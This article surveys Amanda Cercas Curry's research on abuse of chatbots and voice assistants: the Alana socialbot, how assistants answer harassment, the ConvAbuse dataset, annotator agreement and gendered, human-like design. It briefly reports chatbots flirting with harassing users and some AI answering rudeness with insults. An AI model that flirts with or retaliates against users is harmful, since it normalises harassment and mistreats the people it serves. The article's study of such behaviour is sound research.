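# Amanda Cercas Curry on safety, abuse and anthropomorphism in conversational AI

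## Amanda Cercas Curry's career and the chatbots behind her research

Amanda Cercas Curry is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Much of her work concerns conversational AI, which is software such as chatbots and voice assistants that converses with people in text or speech. Since 2018 she and her co-authors have studied how people abuse these systems and how the systems reply, what happens when designers give machines human-like voices or make them appear to have feelings, and which stereotypes about gender, religion and social class language models reproduce. Some of her papers report experiments, while others, such as the 2023 paper "Mirages", argue a position.

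Cercas Curry took her PhD at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh under Verena Rieser, who works on conversational systems. She then became a postdoctoral researcher in MilaNLP, the NLP group at Bocconi University in Milan, and later moved to CENTAI, an AI research institute in Turin. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, lists eleven works with Rieser and ten with Dirk Hovy, a colleague from MilaNLP. Her papers with Rieser are mostly about chatbots and abuse, and those with Hovy are mostly about bias. She also co-hosts *Let's Chat Ethics*, a podcast about the ethics of technology.

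She came to the subject of abuse by accident, and changed the topic of her PhD after reading transcripts of people's conversations with a chatbot. She was leading a team building the chatbot for a competition, and one of her jobs was to find where conversations had gone wrong. She told Jeraj (2021), in *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?*, that she had expected to find bugs and missing functions, but found people sexually harassing the chatbot and threatening to rape it.

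### Alana and the Alexa Prize

The chatbot was Alana, Heriot-Watt's entry to the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams that Amazon first held in 2017. Each team built a socialbot, an open-domain chatbot meant to talk about anything. Amazon's customers in the United States talked to the socialbots on their own Alexa devices and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The grand prize was $1 million for a socialbot that could keep up an engaging conversation for 20 minutes. According to Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, 12 teams competed in 2017, out of more than 100 applications, and Heriot-Watt came third. According to Bocconi University's profile page, *Amanda Cercas Curry*, she led Heriot-Watt's team in 2018, when it again reached the finals.

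Alana was a collection of smaller bots. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version. Some of the bots were rule-based, meaning that people wrote their replies or the rules behind them. One of these, Persona, kept Alana's preferences, such as its taste in music, consistent from turn to turn and held the prepared answers to sexual remarks. Another, Eliza, extended an existing chatbot in the style of the 1966 program ELIZA. Other bots were data-driven, meaning that they took their replies from past text or learned from it. The main one was NewsBot, which searched an index of news summaries for something close to what the user had just mentioned. Alana also had a quiz, a weather bot, a store of facts and jokes, and a question-answering engine.

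At each turn any of the bots could propose a reply. Alana filtered out profanity and then chose in three steps:

1. If the quiz, the fact bot, the weather bot, Persona or the question-answering engine had produced a reply, Alana used it, in that order of priority.
2. Failing that, NewsBot took precedence if its reply stayed on a news story that had already come up.
3. Only then did a ranker score the remaining candidates, and the highest score won.

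If no candidate was left, the user heard a random fun fact.

The team tried two kinds of ranker in the 2017 semi-finals. The first was a formula with hand-set weights. It strongly rewarded replies that named the same people or things as the user, gave a little credit for questions, and penalised repetition and dull phrases such as "I don't know". The second was trained on 60,000 examples from a month of live conversations with customers. The team marked every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 as good, and every reply in one rated 1 or 2 as bad. This method is crude, because a terrible reply in an otherwise pleasant chat counts as good, but customers rated only whole conversations. The trained ranker classified 69.4% of a separate set of examples correctly. In live use, it averaged a rating of 3.28 over 272 conversations, against 3.26 over 191 for the formula. Papaioannou and colleagues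 took this as a sign that training on customer feedback improves the system, but a gap of 0.02 points over a few hundred conversations is far too small to show that.

By the 2018 semi-finals, the system no longer used the ranker. *Alana v2* (Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2018) describes a priority list with some hand-weighted randomness. A new bot for profanity and abuse was at the top of the list, so the system normally dealt with a detected insult before anything else. The hand-written parts also mattered for ordinary conversation. With Eliza switched off for about a week, the average rating was 3.45, compared with 3.56 at the end of the previous year's competition. The two figures come from different periods, so the drop may have other causes, but a drop makes sense because Eliza handled the vague remarks that no other bot could.

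The Alexa Prize differed from laboratory work in who was talking to the chatbots. In a typical laboratory study, researchers recruit participants, tell them what to do and ask for a rating. Participants who know that a researcher will read the transcript have good reason to behave. Amazon's customers were at home, had chosen to start the conversation and could say what they liked. There were also a great many of them, and the 2017 average alone is based on 30,269 rated conversations. From that year's data, Cercas Curry and colleagues estimated that around 5% of interactions contained profanity or abuse aimed at the system. The data was limited to one country and to owners of one company's devices. It also passed through speech recognition, which makes mistakes, and researchers could not tell from the transcripts alone why a person had said something.

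The 5% figure is also less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. Curry and Rieser (2020), in *Inclusive Conversational AI*, apply it to conversations that were "sexualised in nature", a narrower category than profanity and abuse. They compare it with a figure of up to 30% from Steve Worswick, the developer of the chatbot Mitsuku, and suggest some reasons for the difference. The two teams may have defined abuse differently. Users also typed to Mitsuku, which appeared on screen as a young blonde cartoon woman, whereas they spoke to Alana, which was only a voice. Nobody tested these factors separately, so the explanations remain guesses.

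### Scoring a conversation that has no task

A system that books train tickets succeeds if the user gets the right ticket. Social chat has no such end point, a problem that *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) sets out in a two-page survey. People can rate conversations, but their ratings are subjective, slow to collect and expensive, so the review concentrates on automatic methods and sorts them into three groups.

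Word-overlap metrics come from machine translation and text summarisation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a reference text written by a person. This works tolerably for translation, since two good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but good replies in a conversation do not. In the review's example, a user asks whether the system has read Murakami's new novel. In the reference reply, the system says it has not and asks what the book is about. A system that says it has read the book, but that it was not its favourite, has replied well but scores close to zero.

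Machine-learning methods train a model to judge replies. Some models pick the true next line of a conversation from among decoys, or tell a machine's reply from a person's. The first task has the same flaw as BLEU, because a decoy can also be a good answer. Other models learn to predict the scores that people gave to replies. These came closer to human judgement but tended to favour bland, generic replies. Machine-learning methods in general also need retraining for each new domain.

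Reward-based metrics come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For a single turn, the reward might combine coherence with the previous turn, the amount of new information, and how unlikely the reply is to draw a dull answer. For a whole conversation, it might combine length, variety of vocabulary and the number of consecutive turns on one topic. Cercas Curry and colleagues object that people mostly choose these measures by hand, with little evidence that users care about them, and that a series of coherent turns may not make a good conversation. The criticism also applied to their own system, Alana, whose hand-weighted ranker used several of the same measures.

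They planned to do better by using the Alexa Prize data to predict customers' ratings, but the attempt went badly. In the 2018 Alana paper, ratings had almost no correlation with the length of a conversation (0.11, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) or with positive remarks from the user (also 0.11). Length correlated with positive remarks (0.67), but also with negative ones (0.49). Given enough data, a neural ranker trained on length was better than one trained on ratings at picking out replies that users had praised. Cercas Curry and colleagues concluded that ratings were too unstable to serve as a training target. Length is a flawed target too, because a long conversation can be an argument.

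### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Detecting abuse looks easier to score than chat, because a message either is abusive or is not. In practice somebody has to decide which. Researchers give the same messages to several annotators, people who label examples, and check how far the labels match. Raw agreement flatters the result when most messages are harmless, since two annotators who label almost everything "not abusive" will agree nearly all the time whatever they think abuse is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

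$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 messages. Each marks 20 as abusive, and they agree on 15 of those. They also agree that 75 messages are harmless, so $p_o$ is 0.90. By chance they would both say "abusive" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both say "harmless" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 90%.

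Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and in this example it also comes to about 0.69. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a scale of severity, it can also count confusing "mild" with "severe" as worse than confusing neighbouring grades.

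Neither measure shows whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tested this on four language tasks and found that people contradicted their own earlier labels around 25% of the time. Some apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

The labels then serve as the answer key for a classifier, a program that assigns labels automatically. Suppose the annotators' final labels mark 20 of the 100 messages as abusive, and the classifier flags 10 messages, of which 8 are abusive. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 8 out of 10 or 0.80. Recall is the share of the abusive messages that it finds, 8 out of 20 or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40), or about 0.53. The harmonic mean stays close to the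 lower number, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. Simple accuracy can be misleading here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of the 100 messages.

Alana's abuse detector had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.18 on generally offensive messages, for an F1 of 0.29. On sexual remarks and hate speech, its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.05. The team deliberately favoured precision, because a user who is told off for an innocent remark may well leave. As a result, the detector missed more than four in five offensive messages and nearly all of the sexual ones, so most abuse never triggered the replies the team had written for it. In 2021, Cercas Curry and others released ConvAbuse, a set of labelled conversations intended to improve detection.

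### The public debate, 2017 to 2019

Journalists had started asking about harassment of voice assistants before her first study of it appeared. In February 2017 the news site Quartz published a test of Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home, part of which is reprinted in Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa*. The reporter made lewd and insulting remarks to each assistant, repeated them to see whether the replies changed or hardened, and sorted the replies by type. Google Home mostly failed to understand. The assistants usually dodged the remark, sometimes answered with thanks or flirtation, and rarely told the user to stop. One reporter chose the insults and sorted the replies, so the test was only a sample of what the products did. In 2018 Cercas Curry and Rieser tested how a much wider range of systems responded to harassment, using prompts from real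 users.

During the #MeToo movement, the wave of public accusations of sexual misconduct that began in late 2017, the campaign site Care2 petitioned Apple and Amazon to reprogram Siri and Alexa to push back against harassment. VentureBeat reported that the petitioners suggested replies such as "That's not an okay thing to say to me", or statistics about harassment. The petition had 8,044 signatures at the time of the report, out of a goal of 10,000.

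The most prominent intervention was *I'd Blush if I Could*, published in May 2019 by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The title was Siri's former reply to users who called it a bitch. Most of the publication concerns the shortage of women and girls with digital skills, according to the 2019 page of the same name by EQUALS, UNESCO's partner in the work. One of its three parts is a think piece on voice assistants, which criticises those with female personas for "deflecting, lacklustre or apologetic responses to verbal sexual harassment", as quoted by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By April 2019 Apple had changed Siri's reply to "I don't know how to respond to that". Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* links the change to the Quartz test.

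UNESCO asked companies and governments to do several specific things:

- stop making digital assistants female by default;
- explore whether a neutral "machine gender" for voice assistants is feasible;
- program assistants to discourage gender-based insults and abusive language;
- encourage interoperability, so that people are not tied to one company's assistant.

The first three appear in SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*, along with the call for interoperability. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* adds a recommendation to develop the advanced technical skills of women and girls so that they can help steer new technology.

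UNESCO also cited a figure that at least 5% of interactions with voice assistants were sexually explicit. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* traces this figure to Robin Labs, whose assistant served truckers and other drivers. It is separate from the Alana estimate, which covers different users and uses a different definition.

The recommendations rest on the claim that hearing a female voice put up with abuse leads people to expect the same of women. Curry and Rieser shared this worry and called for more assertive assistants, but wrote that the effect on society was still unknown. Rieser later led a three-year, publicly funded project to investigate the claim. According to UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, the project combined research on conversational AI, social stereotyping and digital education. Its work on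 abuse covered how to detect it, how to reply to it, and how to design personas that might attract less of it.

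## Abuse of chatbots: how systems answer it and how it is defined and detected

Cercas Curry and her co-authors give two reasons for discouraging abuse of chatbots, neither of which treats the chatbot as a victim. First, *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) calls the abuse objectionable because of its "mimesis", or imitation, of the misogyny and harassment that women suffer. Many assistants have female personas, so a submissive reply to a sexual insult repeats a stereotype about how women respond to such remarks. The second reason is a prediction that people who get used to abusing machines may treat other people worse.

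The first reason does not depend on the second. A company that writes a coy answer to a sexual insult has presented the exchange as normal, whatever the user does next. But imitating harassment is not enough to make an act wrong, since an actor playing a harasser does it too. The argument is strongest where other people are listening, such as children in a home with a smart speaker. Lima and Morisseau (2025), who are critics of the wider case, agree in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that a system's replies can make sexist treatment look normal.

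### Does the behaviour carry over to people?

The prediction is old. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites Kant for the worry that cruelty to one kind of being spreads to others, and notes that this rests on an empirical hypothesis. In 2018 the evidence for that hypothesis was thin. Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo*, cited research on violent video games and a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers. That finding shows people carrying habits over to machines, but the prediction requires the reverse. Lima and Morisseau note that researchers have since largely revised the claim that video games make players violent.

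Newer experiments do find that interacting with machines can affect how people treat other people. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two studies with 1,261 participants. All of them worked with the same language model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI later judged a stranger's work more harshly. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the participants had only worked with the AI, not abused it.

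*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) is the closest test of hostility. The researchers told American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. The supervisors then answered an email from a subordinate who had forgotten a required testing step before a product's release. Emails from the blaming group scored 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for the praising group. Bernays and colleagues report no such difference between the blaming and neutral groups, so praise may have reduced negative emotion as much as blame increased it. The participants were also treating ChatGPT as instructed, and the effect may have lasted only minutes.

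Any link between abusing machines and abusing people may arise because unpleasant people are unpleasant to everything, rather than because abuse carries over from machines to people. Strait, Contreras and Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, found that Twitter users who abused robots were also more abusive in general. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, call the findings on carry-over limited and sometimes indirect. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, think carry-over is likely but say it is unclear how long it lasts or how large it is in the real world. None of these studies shows that abusing a female-voiced assistant makes anyone more likely to abuse women.

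### How systems replied in 2018

To find out how chatbots respond to sexual harassment, Cercas Curry and Rieser sampled sexually explicit remarks from 360,000 Alexa Prize conversations and condensed them into 35 prompts. These included questions about gender and sexuality, sexualised comments, sexualised insults and sexual requests. The researchers tested the prompts on four commercial assistants (Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana), four rule-based chatbots and four data-driven ones. They also tested chatbots built for sexual conversation, as an example of how a general-purpose system should not behave.

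This produced 689 replies. Two annotators sorted them into 14 types, with a kappa of 0.66, and the types fell into three groups:

- Nonsensical replies made up 40.5%. They included incoherent or ungrammatical text, search results, "I don't know" and no answer at all.
- Negative replies made up 26.1%. They included polite and humorous refusals, deflection, telling the user off and insulting the user back.
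- Positive replies made up the remaining third. The system answered the question, joked or flirted. Flirting alone accounted for 22% of all replies, mostly because of the sex chatbots.

Commercial assistants often answered questions about their gender directly, but as the prompts became more offensive, they offered search results or said they did not understand. Siri was the exception and usually told users off for insults. Rule-based chatbots varied most. ELIZA mainly deflected, because its rules turn almost any remark back into a question. Data-driven systems gave mostly incoherent replies, but they sometimes returned insults, and some of their replies seemed flirtatious.

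Earlier researchers had suggested that data-driven chatbots misbehave because they learn from biased text. Cercas Curry and Rieser tested this with one of their data-driven systems, a sequence-to-sequence model, which is a neural network that learns to turn one string of words into another. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of Reddit posts and replies filtered for profanity, but it still seemed to flirt. When asked about the size of its breasts, it answered, "How about you ask me?" Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that the problem came from the way people construct meaning in context, not from bias in the data.

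They have a point about context. In the follow-up study, the same model answered "I love watching porn" with "Please tell me more about that!", which would be harmless if the user had mentioned gardening. But the experiment does not rule out the training data as a cause. A filter built around swear words misses innuendo and flirting that contain none. The experiment also did not include a copy of the model trained on unfiltered posts, so it is unclear whether filtering reduced the flirting. The result shows that removing swear words is not enough to make a chatbot respond well to harassment.

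### Which replies people found appropriate

The 2018 study described replies but did not establish which were better. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked 472 online workers to rate them. They expanded the set of prompts to 109 and collected 2,441 replies. Workers saw a prompt with four replies and rated how appropriate each was, meaning "acceptable behaviour in a work environment". Cercas Curry and Rieser excluded incoherent and ungrammatical replies and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

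| Response strategy | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.165 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.186 |
| Joke | 0.429 | 0.174 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 | 0.178 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.186 |
| Deflection | 0.414 | 0.184 |
| Playing along | 0.408 | 0.187 |
| Humorous refusal | 0.406 | 0.182 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 | 0.197 |
| Search results | 0.391 | 0.191 |
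| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.211 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.219 |

Polite refusal was rated highest and retaliation lowest, but the ratings overlapped considerably. The gap between the two averages is 0.139, less than one standard deviation. The nine strategies from "no answer" to "search results" lie within 0.054, under a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a polite refusal would be higher than one of silence only about 56% of the time, and higher than one of retaliation about 69% of the time. With over 1,500 ratings per strategy on average, even a small gap can be statistically reliable, but the order of the middle nine is of little use to a designer.

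The low score for flirting is also partly due to the method. To exclude careless workers, the researchers removed anyone who usually rated the sex chatbots highly. This probably caught people who were clicking at random, but it would also have removed anyone who found flirtatious replies acceptable.

Ratings of some strategies varied with age. Raters aged 45 and over scored jokes at 0.308, while the younger groups scored them between 0.427 and 0.445. The youngest raters, aged 18 to 24, were less satisfied than others with "I don't know" and with evasive answers. Men and women gave similar ratings. Only 190 raters had usable demographic data, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

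Ratings also depended on the type of abuse. Telling the user off ranked third after a sexualised insult but eighth after a question about gender or sexuality. Avoiding a direct answer was the best-rated reply to a sexual request, at 0.483, but among the worst to a question about gender, at 0.376. Polite refusal ranked first or second for every type of abuse, but the commercial assistants seldom used it. Cortana did so 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. The model trained on filtered Reddit posts scored 0.379, level with two of the sex chatbots.

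### Whether the abuse stopped

The raters were judging other people's conversations, so their scores could not show whether a reply would stop an abusive user. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged this and called stopping the abuse the ultimate goal. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) at Stanford University then tested replies on real users in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. They built the experiment into their own Alexa Prize chatbot and collected 13,276 conversations containing offensive remarks over three months in 2020.

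When the chatbot said only that it would rather not talk about that, the user made another offensive remark in 92% of conversations. When it also changed the subject, for example by asking about the user's favourite musician, the figure fell to 47%. When it asked users why they had made the remark, the figure was 95%. The polite refusal that crowd workers liked best therefore did little by itself. Changing the subject may work partly because a question gives the user something else to answer.

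When the chatbot changed the subject, the figure was 47% whether it first pointed out that the remark was inappropriate or politely avoided it. On these numbers, an assertive assistant can object to an insult without making a repeat more likely, provided that it also changes the subject. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring abuse may reinforce stereotypes about women even if it works. They measured behaviour only within a conversation, so any lasting effect on users is untested.

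### ConvAbuse

A system has to detect abuse before it can use any of these replies. Most training data for abuse detectors came from Twitter or Wikipedia, where people mainly talk to or about other people. Cercas Curry and colleagues built the ConvAbuse dataset from real conversations with three systems. Alana was a voice-based socialbot on Amazon's devices. ELIZA was a text version of the 1966 chatbot that imitated a therapist, and its conversations dated from 2002 to 2007. CarbonBot, on Facebook Messenger, tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights.

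The data has 6,837 examples, each with any preceding turns of the conversation. Eight gender-studies students, six women and two non-binary people, supplied 20,710 ratings, and at least three of them rated each example. They graded severity from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (ambiguous) to −3 (strongly abusive). For abusive remarks, they also recorded the target, whether the abuse was explicit or implicit, and one or more types, such as sexism, racism, sexual harassment or an attack on intelligence.

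Annotators agreed more on some questions than on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96 for racism, 0.84 for sexual harassment, 0.69 for whether a remark was abusive, 0.63 for sexism, 0.46 for severity and 0.26 for whether the abuse was explicit. Annotators disagreed about sexism partly because some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist and others did not.

In ConvAbuse, users aimed 92% of the abuse at the system itself. In a comparable Twitter dataset, under half of the abusive posts addressed the person being spoken to. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse in ConvAbuse, at about 40%, followed by sexism at 19% and attacks on intelligence at 12%. The researchers deliberately enriched the ConvAbuse sample with abusive language, so these shares do not show how common abuse is in everyday use.

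The difference in language affected how well detectors worked. Cercas Curry and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on several datasets and tested it on ConvAbuse, scoring it by the average of its F1 scores for abusive and non-abusive remarks. Training on ConvAbuse gave 88.9 out of 100. Training on a set of Wikipedia comments about 40 times larger gave 88.4, but only 83.7 when the set was cut to about the size of ConvAbuse. Training on the Twitter data gave 37.6, below the roughly 45 that a program would score if it never flagged anything. A large enough outside dataset can therefore make up for the difference in language, but a small one may be useless.

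Alana received significantly more sexist and sexual abuse than the other two systems. It had a female voice, ELIZA had a female-sounding name, and CarbonBot had no gender markers, but other differences between the systems could also explain the result. Alana's users were chatting aloud at home, while CarbonBot's were typing to a Facebook bot about air travel, and some of them seem to have been climate-change deniers looking for an argument. ELIZA's conversations were more than a decade older. The researchers also labelled all of CarbonBot's conversations but selected the others partly by abusive keywords. Isolating the effect of gender would require giving otherwise identical chatbots different voices or names and assigning users to them at random.

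### Whose judgement counts

Most datasets reduce several annotators' answers to a single label by majority vote. ConvAbuse kept every answer, on the grounds that abuse is subjective and voting can erase minority views. This made it useful for *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), a competition on learning from disagreement that used ConvAbuse as one of its four datasets. The competition used 4,050 ConvAbuse examples, and annotators agreed completely on 86% of them.

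Competing systems had to predict how the annotators had divided, not just which side had won. The main score was cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of annotators who chose label $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability the system assigned to it. Lower scores are better. One ConvAbuse user wrote "you smell kinda fishy", and the four annotators split evenly on whether this was abusive. A system that predicted 50% for each label would score 0.69, the best possible score for that example. A system that was 95% sure the remark was harmless would score 1.52. Majority voting cannot settle such ties, and the organisers chose the single label for them at random. A third competition followed in 2025, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025).

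In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat question part of this approach, although Cercas Curry and Abercrombie had both worked on ConvAbuse and Abercrombie had helped to run the 2023 competition. They argue that researchers have confused hate with offence. Offence is a feeling of outrage or disgust, and only the person who feels it can report it. Hate, in the form of sexism, racism and other "isms", relies on stereotypes about a group. Stereotypes belong to a culture and can be catalogued, so researchers can determine whether a statement contains one in a given time and place, even if nobody takes offence. For example, "Women need to be protected" carries the stereotype that women are weak, even though it may sound kind to many readers.

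On this view, when annotators disagree about sexism, some judgements are more valid than others. Some annotators may lack the experience to recognise a stereotype, and others may be reluctant to call beliefs they share sexist. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat recommend labelling hate and offence separately, recruiting annotators with relevant experience and letting people skip examples they are not equipped to judge. Another of the competition's datasets supports their view. Three Muslim immigrants and three other people labelled its tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups were completely opposed, the Muslim annotators saw hate and the others did not. If the disagreements were only a matter of individual taste, some should have gone the other way.

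"You smell kinda fishy" is a harder test. Comparing women's bodies to fish is an old misogynistic insult, and an annotator who had never heard it could miss the stereotype, which would be a gap in knowledge, as the 2024 paper argues. But the chatbot had said "Oh, i smell funny" three turns earlier, so the user may just have been continuing a silly joke. The annotators could all recognise the insult and agree that it is sexist but still disagree about whether this user meant it, because the transcript doesn't make that clear.

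Separate labels would help, because the 2–2 split does not show whether the annotators disagreed about a stereotype, the user's meaning or how rude the remark was. Choosing annotators for their experience would help less. ConvAbuse's annotators were mostly women and all studied gender, yet their alpha for sexism was 0.63. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat acknowledge that the boundaries of isms are fuzzy and that finding the right annotators for every example is probably impossible. Even with separate labels, the individual answers are worth keeping because they show where a remark is ambiguous.

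### Current practice

Some companies have tried to make assistants more assertive. Lima and Morisseau describe a 2022 campaign by Unilever's Lux brand that had Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults, the strategy that crowd workers rated lowest. In 2024, Amazon Italia and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa feature that explains why a remark is sexist and gives facts about verbal abuse. Lima and Morisseau expect such lectures to backfire because people resist attempts to control them. Their evidence comes from other settings, including a study of how Chinese students reacted to positive gender stereotypes, so their prediction still needs to be tested on these features. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* reports retaliation outside such campaigns, in a study where AI sometimes answered rudeness more rudely than people did.

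In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gave two of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may do this only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user cannot send new messages in the ended conversation but can start another immediately.

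Anthropic's main reason for letting Claude leave potentially distressing conversations is the model's possible welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, but considers the feature an easy precaution. Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote in 2018 that the well-being of the systems was not in question, and their concern was with women and with what users learn. Both reasons can support the same feature, but they would shape it differently. Leaving is enough to spare the model, but to discourage harassment the chatbot also needs to respond to a single sexist insult, long before the last resort, and explain to the user what was wrong with it.

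## Human-like design: gender, anthropomorphism and simulated empathy

After UNESCO criticised assistants that were female by default, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser (2020) asked members of the public what they would like instead. *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes* reports on a two-day online workshop attended by 72 people, 34 of whom filled in a questionnaire about their ideal assistant. Of those 34, 32.4% wanted a robotic voice, 26.5% a gender-neutral one, 20.6% a female one and 11.8% a male one. Of the 14 existing chatbots that the researchers examined, 71% were female by default.

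More participants wanted the assistant to be identifiably human than to be a robot or an animal, and the most popular age was 25 to 40. Cercas Curry and colleagues concluded that users should be able to configure their own assistants. The sample was very small, and the participants had signed up for talks on gendered technology, including one by an author of the UNESCO report, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public wants. Letting users choose may not reduce stereotyping either, because most could still choose a female assistant.

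Companies had meanwhile begun to deny that their assistants had a gender. Amazon's guidelines gave Alexa a persona but no gender identity, and Apple told developers not to call Siri "he" or "she". In *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues checked these claims against how people wrote about the assistants. They collected 39,123 reviews and Reddit posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant.

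| Assistant and source | she/her (%) | he/him (%) | they/them (%) | it (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 70.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 26.8 |
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 76.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| Alexa, Reddit | 74.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 19.9 |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 36.8 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 55.4 |
| Google Assistant, Reddit | 11.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| Siri, Reddit | 81.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 10.7 |

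People mostly called Alexa and Siri "she", even though Siri also came with male voices. This finding comes from counting pronouns rather than people, so those who wrote at length count for more. Calling a device "she" is also weak evidence that someone thinks of it as a person, since people call ships "she" too.

The researchers then asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as "Do you have kids?" Two annotators marked whether each reply showed sentience or claimed a uniquely human activity (agreement: kappa = 0.67). They marked 47% of Google Assistant's replies as human-like, 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's. Part of the gap arose because Siri failed to answer 63% of the questions and Google Assistant only 8%. Assuming no non-answers or search results were marked as human-like, the shares among the remaining replies were about 64% for Google Assistant, 50% for Alexa and 43% for Siri.

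Google Assistant gave more human-like replies than Alexa or Siri, but people called it "it" more often than the other two. Abercrombie and colleagues think this is probably because it is the only one without a woman's name. The three products also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that the name is the cause. The wording of the replies probably mattered less, because two tests for stereotypically female language found almost none.

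### Why chatbots seem human

*Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument from gender to human-likeness in general. The position paper opposes "gratuitous" human-like features. It begins with why people personify machines, drawing on a theory by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. People know best what it is like to be human, so they first understand unfamiliar things in human terms, then correct that guess as they learn more. They do this more when they want to predict what something will do, which is easier if it seems to have intentions. They also do it more when they want company, so lonely people may be more prone to it. The process is mostly automatic, so someone can know that a chatbot is software and still treat it as a person.

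Human-likeness is also a matter of degree. Any system that converses in language and does a job that people do is human-like to some extent, and each further feature adds to the effect. The paper borrows a comparison from the philosopher Roger Scruton: no single brushstroke makes a portrait, but after enough of them the viewer sees a face. It sorts the brushstrokes into four groups:

- **Voice.** Listeners infer age, personality and background from a voice alone. Hesitations such as "um" add to the effect. Google's Duplex, which made phone calls, used them so well that people believed they were talking to a person.
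- **Content.** Systems express opinions and sympathy, call themselves "I", and claim to have families or eat food. In one study that the paper cites, crowd workers judged 20–30% of the output of nine systems to be impossible for a machine.
- **Style.** Pleasantries, expressions of doubt and invented personal histories all resemble human conversation.
- **Role.** Designers present systems as secretaries or as experts, and describe them with words such as "know", "think" and "understand".

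Human-like design is said to cause three kinds of harm. Users may trust answers that don't deserve it, especially if they are children, ill or isolated. Female personas may reinforce stereotypes about women. And because the systems work best with the speech of white, affluent Americans, other people have to change how they talk. The third harm is the least connected to anthropomorphism, since a speech recogniser that can't process an accent will fail whether or not it has a name and a personality.

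The recommendations are broad. Designers should expect people to personify their systems, ask whether human-like features suit each use, stop treating human-likeness as a research goal in itself, and describe systems in less human terms. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that context matters, because shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner is less worrying than confiding in a chatbot sold as empathetic.

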